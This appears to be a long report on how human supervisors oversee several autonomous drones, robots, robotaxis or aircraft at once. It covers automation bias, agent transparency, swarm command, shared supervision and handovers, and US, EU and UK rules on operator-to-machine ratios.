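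### Approving, vetoing and double-checking

Chen and colleagues summarise two simulations in which Ruff and colleagues compared ways of handling imperfect advice. In the first, from 2002, people controlled one, two or four drones by hand, by approving the software's actions, or by vetoing them. The software was right either 100% or 95% of the time.

People destroyed the most targets per missile and had the best situation awareness with the approval version. But when the software was right 95% of the time, this version was also more work than the veto version, because people double-checked the advice. Adding drones raised trust in the approval version when the software was perfect, but lowered trust in both versions when it was wrong 5% of the time.

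The second simulation, from 2004, used two or four drones and didn't confirm the advantage of approval. People rarely used the software's suggestions, though they used them somewhat more when short of time. Time pressure increased workload with the veto version but not with approval, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A supervisor who takes a veto seriously has to check each action before the countdown ends, so a veto doesn't necessarily save work. Together, the two studies support requiring approval for risky actions, but only if people have enough time to check each action before approving it.

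In the air-defence experiment from earlier sections, commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and the 12 participants then had to stop their aircraft from attacking it. They failed to do so more often when they were busy, destroying seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. The busier sessions offered about three chances for this mistake, compared with two in the quieter ones, which is too small a difference to explain the result.

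In one experiment, people whose software fired unless they vetoed it tended to understand the current situation best, but they destroyed more cancelled targets than people using the two intermediate levels of automation. This looks like automation bias. However, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and people who fired by hand also made more of these mistakes than the intermediate groups, so the experiment can't show that firing by default caused them.

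### Explaining the advice

An explanation might help the supervisor recognise bad advice. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model describes three levels of information that an agent can show, which roughly follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | What the agent shows | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing or proposing | Send Drone 3 to the ridge |
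| 2 | Why | A walker saw the hiker there, and Drone 3 is the nearest drone with enough battery |
| 3 | What it expects | Arrival in four minutes, with a 20% chance that fog blocks the camera |

At level 1, the supervisor has to work out whether the ridge is a good idea. At level 2, she can spot the mistake immediately if she heard the ranger's message, because she knows the stated reason is false. Level 3 wouldn't reveal this mistake, but it could reveal others, such as a plan in which a drone reaches the gully after the fog does.

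Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people commanding a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant worked with all three levels of transparency, and the researchers measured performance, trust and workload.

In other tests of displays based on the model, greater transparency improved people's performance and helped them match their trust to what the agent deserved (*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, 2017). The tests covered one display for soldiers working with a ground robot and another for managing a team of different vehicles. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that greater transparency need not increase workload.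 Adding information about uncertainty didn't increase trust further.

Showing an agent's uncertainty could help people decide better when to rely on it, even if their average trust stays the same. A display that reveals a weak recommendation should lower trust in that recommendation.

Wright and colleagues found that giving people more access to an agent's reasoning can first reduce complacency and then increase it. This may be because a short reason gives the supervisor something to check, while a long one takes too much time to read and makes the advice look thorough. If each of 50 recommendations in a 12.5-minute session takes an extra five seconds to read, the extra reading takes up a third of the session.

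Explanations from a language model would need particularly careful testing. The model can write a plausible reason for almost any plan, including a bad one, and the reason may have little to do with how the planning software chose the plan. Any test of language-model planning should therefore compare how often supervisors reject wrong plans, and how long they take to decide, with and without these explanations.

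### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Marking uncertain recommendations can save a supervisor time as well as help her catch errors. Suppose the software marks 30 of its 100 recommendations as uncertain, and these contain eight of the ten errors. At 20 seconds each, checking those 30 takes 10 minutes, and checking all 100 takes 33. If she spots 80% of the errors in the recommendations she checks, she catches about six by checking only the marked ones, compared with eight by checking them all.

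This works only if the software can detect when its own recommendations are weak. In the missile experiment, the aid had no access to the intelligence report, so nothing in its data indicated that its recommendation was uncertain. The drone agent likewise has no access to what the ranger says. The supervisor therefore also needs to know what information the agent uses, so that she can watch for events that information doesn't cover.

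Offering alternatives gives the supervisor other plans to consider when she rejects the first choice. But students in the missile experiment had three ranked options and were still less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Leaving out the ranking would make people compare the options properly, but it would slow their decisions. If she needs 15 seconds to judge each plan, comparing three takes 45 seconds. She has time for that before a risky move, but not for every blocked drone.

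Another remedy is to ask the supervisor for her own decision before showing her the advice. Suppose there are two options, she is right 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree 74% of the time, and when they do, they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the software is right 69% of the time. A disagreement is therefore a good reason for her to take a second look, but not to insist on her own answer.

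Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. Those who decided before seeing the aid's answer tended to keep their own, even when it was worse. In a related experiment, those who saw the answer together with the picture tended to rely on it too much. Asking supervisors to decide before they see the advice may therefore replace overreliance with a tendency to reject better advice, perhaps because reconsidering a decision is extra work.

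It is also slow. If she needs 30 seconds to decide for herself, 50 recommendations take 25 minutes, twice as long as the whole warehouse session. It makes more sense for a few decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as ending the search of the gully.

The display should also be consistent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly warning existing users when an upgrade departs from the established design. For instance, if an orange message has always meant optional advice, an update shouldn't make it mean that a drone will act unless the supervisor objects.

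Training can help with both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chen and colleagues cite research in which combining performance feedback with practice scenarios made people less likely to misjudge whether the aid was better, and less likely to refuse it when they knew it was. For a drone supervisor, the scenarios should include plenty of wrong recommendations, and the feedback should show separately how many of these she followed and how many correct ones she rejected. The training should take place in a simulator, because a deliberately wrong recommendation during a real search could send a drone away from the hiker.

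## Commanding groups and sharing robots between supervisors

Good advice can help a supervisor choose which drone to attend to next, but she still deals with drones one at a time. She can manage many more by commanding several as a group or by sharing them with other supervisors.

### How work grows with the team

As a team of drones gets larger, some of the supervisor's tasks grow faster than others. Checking each drone's battery and camera takes twice as long with twice as many drones. Drawing a search area on the map takes the same time for six drones as for 100, if software divides the area among them. The work of keeping drones out of each other's way grows faster than the number of drones, because each new drone has to avoid all the others.

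The table shows ten minutes of such work, assuming a check takes 10 seconds per drone, each pair of drones has a 2% chance of a route conflict, and a conflict takes 20 seconds to sort out.

| Work in ten minutes | 6 drones | 12 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each drone | 1 min | 2 min | 17 min |
| Setting the search area | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Sorting out route conflicts | 0.1 min | 0.4 min | 33 min |
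| Total | 2.1 min | 3.4 min | 51 min |

Conflicts take a supervisor little time to settle with six drones, but 100 drones produce more than half an hour of this work every ten minutes. One person can command 100 drones only if software settles nearly all of the conflicts. Even then, she has only about five seconds per drone every ten minutes, so she also needs software to check the healthy drones.

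Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, call the goal "scale invariance", meaning an operator can manage a swarm of any size because the interface leaves out details about individual robots. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one way to do this. The user marks important regions on a tablet, and the robots adjust their paths so that the time they spend in each region matches the marks. The developers tried this in the field but had not yet tested how much mental capacity it leaves the user for other work.

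### One commander and about 100 robots

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested group command outdoors in its OFFSET programme. Teams sent swarms of drones and small ground robots into mock towns on army training sites to find and secure targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) analyses one team's work at the final exercise in November 2021 and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

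The commander saw a model of the town in a virtual reality headset and gave orders called tactics, such as "surveil this building". Software chose nearby robots with the right cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. The commander could also pick a labelled group or individual robots, which gave more control but took longer. The team prepared larger plans before each mission. On one day, the commander loaded a plan of eight tactics, each for several robots, and launched it within seconds.

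On the main days of the study, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones, though they weren't all active at once. In the first 35 minutes of one shift, the commander used 74 of the 91 real robots, many more than once.

Two people took turns as commander. They wore sensors, and an algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Adams and colleagues report that 3.2% of the estimates showed overload, though their counts (377 out of 12,181) work out to 3.1%, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The share rose to 16.2% during the 35 minutes when important visitors were watching.

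These percentages are imprecise, and the true share of time in overload could be well above or below 3%. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with a fixed average from a model of a different job. The commander's work was heavily visual, and a fixed average can't rise when many robots need attention at once, so the method could have missed overload at the busiest moments. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the lost readings with random values in the normal range. Stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, which could have made overload appear more common than it was.

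Changes within a shift are more informative. The longest overload in the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The network was failing at the time, and the commander was struggling to give orders to about 30 simulated robots. Half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than 100 simulated robots with a mostly normal workload. Simulated robots can't block each other, so they are easier to command than real ones. Still, the number of robots seems to have mattered less than how often the commander had to work around a fault.

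Choosing robots individually was also hard. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the job required constant, detailed orders. The software would assign real and simulated robots to the same tactic, so the commander once had to pick out simulated drones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. Group command saved work only while the commander could trust the software to choose the robots.

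### The people behind the commander

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but other people helped keep it running. They watched for danger in the field, ran the software that passed on the orders, and swapped drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. When simulated enemies disabled many drones, someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. A team member also told the commander which plans and tactics to use, and the experimenter relayed radio messages.

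Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Their results are good evidence that a skilled person can command a swarm of about 100 robots with a crew's help, but they provide little evidence about how a new operator would do or whether a swarm needs fewer people in total. A search team that wants to save staff should count everyone who launches, charges, repairs and watches over the drones.

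The result still far exceeds the limits of about four to 15 robots in earlier experiments. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research had focused on ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs and other barriers that drones often avoid. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed for one operator with more than 150 vehicles.

### What a group display leaves out

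Group displays make individual failures easy to miss. If 19 drones have 70% of their battery left and one has 5%, the group's average is 67%, which looks fine even though one drone is about to come down. Similarly, a progress bar can show that the group has searched 95% of the valley when the unsearched 5% is the gully where the hiker is sheltering.

A better summary would show the lowest battery level beside the average and mark the unsearched places on the map. It should also count the drones that have stopped reporting, because the average may otherwise still include their last healthy readings.

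Hunt and colleagues note that heatmaps and other summaries can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. The OFFSET interface offered both views. It coloured robots by group, and the commander could point at a robot to see its battery, radio link, equipment and current task.

Even so, while launching a group took seconds, finding out what had happened to individual robots was some of the hardest work. On the visitors' day, the commander had the highest workload when trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their jobs or been disabled. The day's longest overload, three minutes and 35 seconds, came later, as the commander tried to establish how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. A display could do much of this counting by labelling each returning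 drone "finished", "disabled" or "low battery".

### A miniature city for 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a display meant to combine an overview of the fleet with detail on individual drones. The supervisor wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature 3D city floating in the room, with the drones, their routes and the finished parts of each building. She can zoom in on one drone, fly it by hand or change its route, then zoom out again. A flat map and a list of every drone's status appear alongside.

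Six experienced drone pilots used it to inspect five simulated buildings in seven-minute sessions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The drones worked on their own but sometimes lost their satellite positioning and needed help. The experimenters paused each session three times to ask SAGAT questions about the mission and the drones, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
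|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Questions about the drones | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots lost track of individual drones much more than of the mission, and most of that loss came as the fleet grew from five to ten drones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the miniature city supports an overall understanding but makes individual drones harder to follow as their number grows. The pattern is plausible, but six people is a small sample, and one of the mission questions probably became easier with more drones. It asked which buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" would often be a good guess.

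The fall in output per drone may not reflect the pilots' performance either, because some drones in the largest fleet were probably running out of work. Multiplying output per drone by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 inspection points, out of 532 available, so the largest fleet had covered about 90% of them.

Pilots managed 15 drones partly by doing less for each one. From trial sessions, the researchers estimated a fan-out of 10.6, meaning each drone takes up 9.4% of a pilot's time, so 15 would need 141%. About half of that work is rerouting drones to improve coverage, and without it 15 drones would need 69%. One pilot described planning routes with a small fleet but concentrating on safety with a large one. Another said of real flights that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

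The experiment didn't compare the miniature city with an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether the city improved awareness. It also didn't test group command. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones according to building and controlling each group as a unit, and testing that would be a natural next experiment.

### Why a shared queue is shorter

When a fleet is too large for one person even with group commands, several supervisors can share it. Engineers write m:N for m people supervising N machines. The supervisors can divide the machines among themselves or all take requests from one queue.

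Suppose two supervisors have 12 drones, with the same average neglect and interaction times as in the single-supervisor queue. If each takes six drones, the average wait is 43 seconds, as before, and 22% of the time one supervisor is idle while at least one drone waits for the other. If they share a queue instead, whoever is free takes the next request.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Drones working on average |
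|---|---|---|
| Six drones each | 43 s | 8.1 of 12 |
| Shared queue | 29 s | 8.6 of 12 |

Sharing adds half a working drone without adding staff. But the calculation assumes that either supervisor can help any drone equally fast, and a supervisor knows six drones of her own better than she would know 12 shared ones. If sharing adds more than about three seconds to each interaction, because she has to ask her colleague something or find out what the drone was doing, the gain disappears.

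Other problems arise between supervisors. Patel (2020), in *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, lists unbalanced workload, uneven awareness and conflict, and argues for interfaces that show each operator what the others are doing. In one OFFSET shift, one commander took the east side of the town and another took the west. They could talk, but neither could see the other's tactics until the software had assigned them to robots. Near the end, both were sending robots to the east side and had to coordinate aloud. The researchers recorded only one commander's workload, which never reached overload, but network failures kept interrupting the shift, so this is weak evidence that sharing made the job easier.

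### Twenty-four robots and two people

*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) compared the two arrangements directly. Twenty-four pairs of people, mostly strangers, looked for victims with 24 simulated robots that explored on their own. In half the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots and couldn't see the camera pictures from the other 12. In the rest, both people saw all 24 pictures and could take over any robot that the other person wasn't driving.

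Each pair did three 25-minute sessions. In one, the software did not intervene. In another, it beeped and suggested switching after 30 seconds on the same robot. In the third, it also forced a switch to a randomly chosen robot five seconds later.

Pairs who shared the robots found about as many victims and made about as many errors as pairs who divided them. The shorter queue predicted for sharing may not have helped because these robots didn't signal for help. People had to spot victims in small camera pictures, and sharing doubled the number of pictures each person watched.

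| Average per session | Divided robots | Shared robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent driving robots by hand | 1,167 s | 1,055 s |
| Time spent talking | 53 s | 178 s |
| Marks deleted | 6.0 | 8.3 |

People who shared robots reported lower workload, especially less effort and frustration. The busier member of each pair benefited most, and the two members differed more in how many victims they found. Gao and colleagues see this as a sign that stronger players were helping weaker ones. The evidence is modest because the workload test seems to count each person's three sessions as three different people, and even then the result was only just significant.

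Among pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors. They may have corrected each other, which would fit the larger number of deleted marks, although that difference was not statistically significant. It's also possible that more capable pairs had more time to talk.

Neither kind of prompt changed the number of victims found, but the prompts did affect how quickly people marked victims when they had their own robots. With suggestions, they marked a victim an average of 88 seconds after it appeared on camera, compared with 103 seconds with no prompts and 129 seconds with forced switches. Forced switching probably slowed people down because they had to work out what a random robot was doing, as players did in the automatic version of the maze game. With shared robots, the prompts did not significantly change this delay, perhaps because one person could deal with a victim while the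 other was busy.

The researchers then built a simulation from the records and varied the conditions. When one group of robots met most of the victims, sharing the robots let both people do the work. When one person was much slower, that person was busy for about three times as long as the other if they divided the robots, and 1.5 times as long if they shared them. But when one person slacked off in quiet moments, sharing left the other with the extra work, so dividing the robots was fairer if victims were evenly spread.

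Some pairs who shared the robots came up with a compromise, dividing the robots by number or location and changing the division when necessary. This is probably the best starting point for the 12 drones. Each supervisor looks after six that she knows and takes one of her colleague's only when it has waited too long. She keeps most of her familiarity with the drones and still gets help during a rush.

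### Handing over a drone

Any such arrangement requires handovers. Two people who both think they control Drone 4 may send it conflicting orders, and if each thinks the other has it, nobody is watching it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a label above each camera picture changed from "autonomous" to "teleop" when someone drove the robot, and some people also called out the robot's number when they took it. These signals prevent some conflicts, but they don't give the new supervisor the information she needs.

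A safe handover should cover at least these points:

| What to pass on | Example for Drone 4 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and control mode | Hovering by the gully, under manual control | The new supervisor waits for it to move by itself |
| Goal and reason | Search the gully, where a hurt hiker could shelter | She sends it somewhere less important |
| Problem and attempted fixes | No clear path; two detours failed | She tries the same detours again |
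| Time limits | Must fly home in nine minutes | It runs out of battery during the repair |
| Restrictions | Rangers below, so stay above 40 metres | She endangers people the map doesn't show |
| Orders not yet carried out | Will return to its lane at 14:30 | It moves off unexpectedly |

Software can fill in the position, control mode, battery level and pending orders. The supervisor has to add whatever she learned by radio or worked out herself, such as the rangers' position. For example, the OFFSET commander had to avoid launching real drones, and a replacement who hadn't heard about that restriction could have hurt someone.

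The new supervisor should then repeat the critical points and accept the drone. Until she does, the old supervisor keeps control. The software should transfer control in a single step and show both of them who has it, so that the drone always has exactly one supervisor.

A 20-second handover takes 40 seconds of working time because it occupies both supervisors. The first supervisor should therefore finish a 30-second repair herself. A handover is worthwhile for a ten-minute problem that would leave her other five drones waiting. She should also hand over before she is completely overloaded, while she still has 20 seconds to explain the problem.

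A supervisor handing over a whole team at the end of a shift has to decide how many drones to transfer at once. Hunt and colleagues studied sudden changes in swarm size by having 34 people watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and name the colour of the one that vanished. When the swarm grew by two or four drones between clips, people tended to report the same workload as when its size stayed constant, or slightly less. When it grew by eight or more, they tended to make more mistakes.

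The researchers also suggest that a large change can "shock" people out of the workload left over from a bigger swarm. Their data don't support this well. They had predicted that larger changes would shift workload further from its usual level, but the shifts became smaller, and they report no significance tests. Watching short clips is also far easier than taking responsibility for drones in flight. Still, transferring drones two at a time is sensible because the new supervisor can check that she understands each pair before the next arrives, while the old one is still there to answer questions.

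## Where one person supervises many machines today

Organisations now put one person in charge of anything from three machines to several dozen, but the jobs differ so much that the ratios are hard to compare. A police drone pilot may have to study live video and talk to officers by radio at the same time, while a robotaxi assistant answers a question from one car and may never deal with that car again. A ratio means little unless the reader also knows what the work involves, how long the person has to do it and what the machine does if the person responds late.

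### Police drones

In September 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed one pilot at the Las Vegas police department to fly up to four drones at once. *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, a summary by the drones' maker, Skydio, lists the main conditions. The drones must stay within three miles, and below 200 feet unless they are within 50 feet of a structure. They may fly over people only if they carry a parachute.

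According to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article on the news site Police1, the New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. Twelve police and sheriff's departments followed in March, including those of New York City and San Francisco. "BVLOS" stands for beyond visual line of sight, which means flying a drone where the pilot can't see it.

Most of the public evidence for the four-drone limit comes from Skydio. The FAA's list of 2026 waivers includes the San Francisco police and the sheriffs of Pasco County and Jefferson Parish, but the entries show only that the FAA waived a rule on avoiding other aircraft, not how many drones each pilot may fly. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) noted that the March announcement didn't include the conditions of each waiver. The number is still believable, because Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First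 Responders* reports that FAA officials at a conference described a typical limit of about one to four.

Few agencies have this permission. DroneXL (2026) counted 14 holders as of March. Between April 2025 and February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies received the ordinary waiver for flying drones out of sight. That waiver is written for one pilot per drone (FAA, *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization*, 2025). The FAA judges requests for more drones case by case.

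A single emergency call can take all of a pilot's attention. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes pilots who read emergency calls, decide which ones need a drone and tell officers what the camera shows. In one case, a caller reported a man waving a gun, and the pilot saw that the man was holding a phone. Pilots probably couldn't do this well for four calls at once, since most of Porat and colleagues' experienced operators gave up on three camera jobs.

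In most of Skydio's own examples, the pilot doesn't have to give several drones close attention at once. A pilot can send a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery, or launch a drone to a new call while the last one flies itself home. For inspections and security patrols, the pilot can start four programmed flights and watch their progress. So one pilot may be able to handle four drones on patrol, but probably only one or two that need close attention.

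A Skydio drone can return without the pilot's help when its battery runs low or it loses its connection, and it can choose another safe landing place if it can't reach its dock. If something threatens the whole group, such as a low-flying helicopter, the pilot can click once to pause all four drones or make them descend. This interrupts drones that were in no danger, but it's faster than working out which one is in the way.

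### Delivery, inspection and security drones

Delivery pilots can supervise more drones because each flight requires less work from them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October 2026 MIT Technology Review profile of Trevor Wischnewsky, who works for the delivery company Flytrex near Dallas. At his busiest, he watches up to 10 drones. That is one employee's peak, so it doesn't show the average load or the legal limit.

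Wischnewsky monitors the drones' deliveries within a three-mile radius but doesn't steer them. He also coordinates with the growing traffic from other companies. Weather is the most common hazard, and he once brought a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. He may have little to do for most of a shift, but when the wind picked up he had to notice one drone out of several and act at once.

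Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, said in 2022 that its aircraft plan and fly their own routes, check their own systems and respond to problems, while pilots oversee many flights across whole service areas. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing allows one person to act as the pilot of more than one drone at a time.

Companies that inspect or guard fixed sites claim more drones per operator. The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023) carries an announcement that one pilot may operate up to 30 Percepto drones. The drones do inspection and monitoring, and the operator can often choose when and where they fly, so a delay is likely to do less harm than it would during an emergency call.

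Some claims also count drones that aren't flying. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* covers Sunflower Labs, whose security drones may fly six at a time under one pilot. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so the company calculates that a pilot can support at least 18 of them. This works if the flights are spread perfectly evenly over the day. If 18 drones each needed to fly for a third of the day at random times, more than six would need to be in the air 39% of the time. A company can schedule routine patrols to avoid this overlap, but not flights that respond to burglaries.

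Even an attentive supervisor can't protect ten drones from every obstacle. Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal* (2026) describes two accidents in late 2025, when Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona and snapped an internet cable in Texas. Both led to federal investigations. The article doesn't connect either accident to the number of drones per person. A drone flying at 10 metres a second reaches a crane 50 metres away in five seconds. A supervisor looking at another drone probably won't notice the crane in time, so the drone has to avoid it by itself.

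### Robotaxis

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from the whole fleet instead of watching a fixed group of cars. With 3,000 cars on the road and about 70 assistants on duty, there would be about 43 cars per assistant. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants were busy 70% of the time, they could answer 5,880 questions an hour, or about two per car. If each car sent six questions an hour, the company would need about 214 assistants. The safe number of cars per assistant therefore depends on how often the cars send questions, which can change when a company updates its software or opens in a new city.

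The average also doesn't show surges in workload, such as the one during the San Francisco power cut. Assistants may have a lighter average workload than a police drone pilot but less time to respond when a car is blocking a junction.

Unlike an assistant, someone steering a car remotely can look after only that car, so a company that uses both assistants and remote drivers should report them separately. It should also publish how many requests for help each car sends per hour and how long the slowest answers take. These figures would be much more useful than a single ratio of cars to staff.

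### Three simulated aircraft over the Bay Area

People who supervise larger aircraft also have to talk with air traffic controllers. In July 2026, NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, announced a simulation in which one person on the ground supervised three aircraft.

The test described in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to NASA's air traffic simulator at Ames Research Center. The aircraft followed fixed instrument-flight routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, alongside simulated conventional traffic. Wisk's supervisors talked directly to controllers during routine flights and during problems that the two organisations had prepared.

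The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured workload with NASA-TLX and the Bedford Workload Scale, on which people rate their spare mental capacity. The announcement included no scores for these measures, so it doesn't yet show that one person can safely supervise three aircraft.

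Radio work could limit how many aircraft one person can supervise, even if the aircraft fly perfectly. If each aircraft needs one 10-second exchange with a controller every minute, three aircraft take up half of the supervisor's time. Two controllers may also call at once. A useful test would have the same supervisors handle one, two and three aircraft and measure how much their answers slow with each added aircraft.

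The table puts these jobs side by side. The response times are rough judgements based on the work.

| Job | Machines per person | Main work | Time to respond | If the person is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police drones | Up to 4 | Studying video, talking to officers, taking over | Seconds during a live call | The drone can fly home by itself for a low battery or lost link |
| Flytrex deliveries | Up to 10 at one pilot's peak | Watching deliveries, weather and traffic | Seconds in sudden wind | The drone keeps flying itself, which may be unsafe in bad weather |
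| Percepto inspections | Up to 30 | Overseeing inspection flights | Often minutes | Part of an inspection may have to wait |
| Waymo assistance | About 70 people for the whole fleet | Answering cars' questions | Seconds in a busy junction | The car may wait and block traffic |
| Wisk simulation | 3 | Talking to controllers, handling problems | Seconds for a radio call | The controller may have to call again or move other traffic |

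### What US rules require

In the US, the FAA's rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) let a pilot fly only one drone at a time. An operator who wants one pilot to fly more must ask the FAA to waive section 107.35. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* list light shows, farm surveys and large mapping jobs as examples of operations where automation and monitoring may justify a waiver.

Applicants have to make a safety case, because the rule sets no standard higher ratio. In *Part 107 Waivers*, the FAA asks how much experience the pilot will have, how many people the operation needs, how the company will train and test them, and whether they will need refresher training. It is mainly concerned with what could go wrong and how the operation would stay safe in unusual circumstances. If an applicant doesn't identify the hazards and propose ways to reduce them, the FAA will reject the application.

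A waiver also names someone who is responsible for safety. One FAA waiver for multiple drones requires a "Responsible Person" to ensure that the pilot and any observers follow its conditions. This gives the regulator a clear contact, but it doesn't by itself protect a pilot whose employer assigns too many drones. The waiver would also need to set a clear limit on the number of drones, and the pilot would need the authority to refuse another launch.

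At the conference described by Zoldi, the FAA's John Meehan said there won't be one ratio of aircraft to pilots for everyone because each company's automation and controls are different. Applicants have to show that going from one aircraft to three doesn't raise the probability of a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground, and that communication, awareness and teamwork hold up as the pilot's workload rises.

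The collision test makes more sense if it compares three drones flown by one pilot with three drones flown by three pilots. If the risk per flight is no higher with one pilot, the shared supervision hasn't made the operation more dangerous. Taken literally, the test is almost impossible to pass, because three drones have roughly three times as many chances to hit something as one, even if each is equally safe.

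The FAA wants to replace many individual waivers with a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments, and another 800 after the FAA reopened the comment period. The rule was still unfinished on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. Until a final rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or other existing approvals.

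Part 108 would also change who is responsible. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes a move from rules centred on individual pilots to approval of whole organisations, which would have to manage safety, maintenance and oversight. Under the FAA's 2025 proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights.

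An organisation-wide approval seems fairer, because the company chooses the software, the number of staff and the length of their shifts. But the company also saves money with every position it removes, so the approval will work well only if the FAA checks how busy the coordinators are.

### Europe and the UK

European rules also depend on a risk assessment for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under EU Regulation 2019/947, these flights normally fall into the "specific" category, and the operator usually needs permission from a national authority. The EU's aviation safety agency publishes ready-made assessments for common types of flight. One of these, PDRA-G01, limits each pilot to one drone at a time, so a company that wants a higher ratio has to justify it with its own risk assessment.

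The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. Among other things, the operator has to show that the crew are trained, fit for duty and able to coordinate, and that the controls suit the job. The UK kept the basic European framework after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority introduced a national version of SORA in 2025. Both versions cover many of the same things as a US waiver, and the acceptable ratio again depends on the operation.

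Some countries have laws defining who must respond when a driverless car has a problem. Germany requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. Naming a responsible operator is useful, but help may still arrive too late if many cars need it at once.

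### The evidence regulators want

NASA sponsors the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, formerly the m:N Working Group, which tries to fill this gap. Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes the group's aim as finding the smallest number of people who can safely oversee a growing fleet, and lists both too little work and too much as dangers.

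One subgroup is developing simulations to estimate when people must intervene, so companies can test their plans before seeking FAA certification. Another is choosing measures of workload, safety and performance. A third studies how remote crews should divide the work and hand aircraft to each other. Other members are looking for gaps in small-drone rules and for ways to run these fleets in the same airspace as other aircraft.

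Measuring how often drones need help is a good first step in estimating how many one person can supervise. Suppose one person supervises 100 drones in the air, and each needs three minutes of help once every ten flying hours. That averages 30 minutes of work an hour, but a storm that makes 40 drones need help within ten minutes creates two hours of work. The simulations therefore need to include common-cause failures, in which one event affects many drones at once.

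Real flights are also needed, but even large trials reveal little about rare accidents. The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country* gives figures from BEYOND, an FAA programme that tests drones with local governments and companies. Its first phase included more than 48,000 flights beyond the operator's sight. Even if none of them had ended in a collision, a standard calculation could rule out only a rate above about 1 in 16,000:

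upper limit ≈ 3 / number of flights without an accident.

The limit has 95% confidence, assuming that the flights are independent and similar to future ones. It would apply to shared supervision only if the pilots in the trial had been supervising several drones. Regulators therefore need records of near misses, late responses and automatic landings, which happen more often than collisions. They also need to know how many drones each pilot had in the air at the time.

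Members of the standards body ASTM International are working on a related proposal to describe how automation changes the person's role, rather than assign each aircraft a fixed level of automation. This would make two jobs easier to compare. A regulator could also test a description such as "must land the drone by hand within 20 seconds" more easily than a label such as "highly automated".

### The case for higher ratios and the objections to it

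The argument for having each person supervise more machines is mainly about staffing. Skydio calls staffing the biggest obstacle for growing drone programmes. NASA is studying remote supervision partly because of rising cargo demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots.

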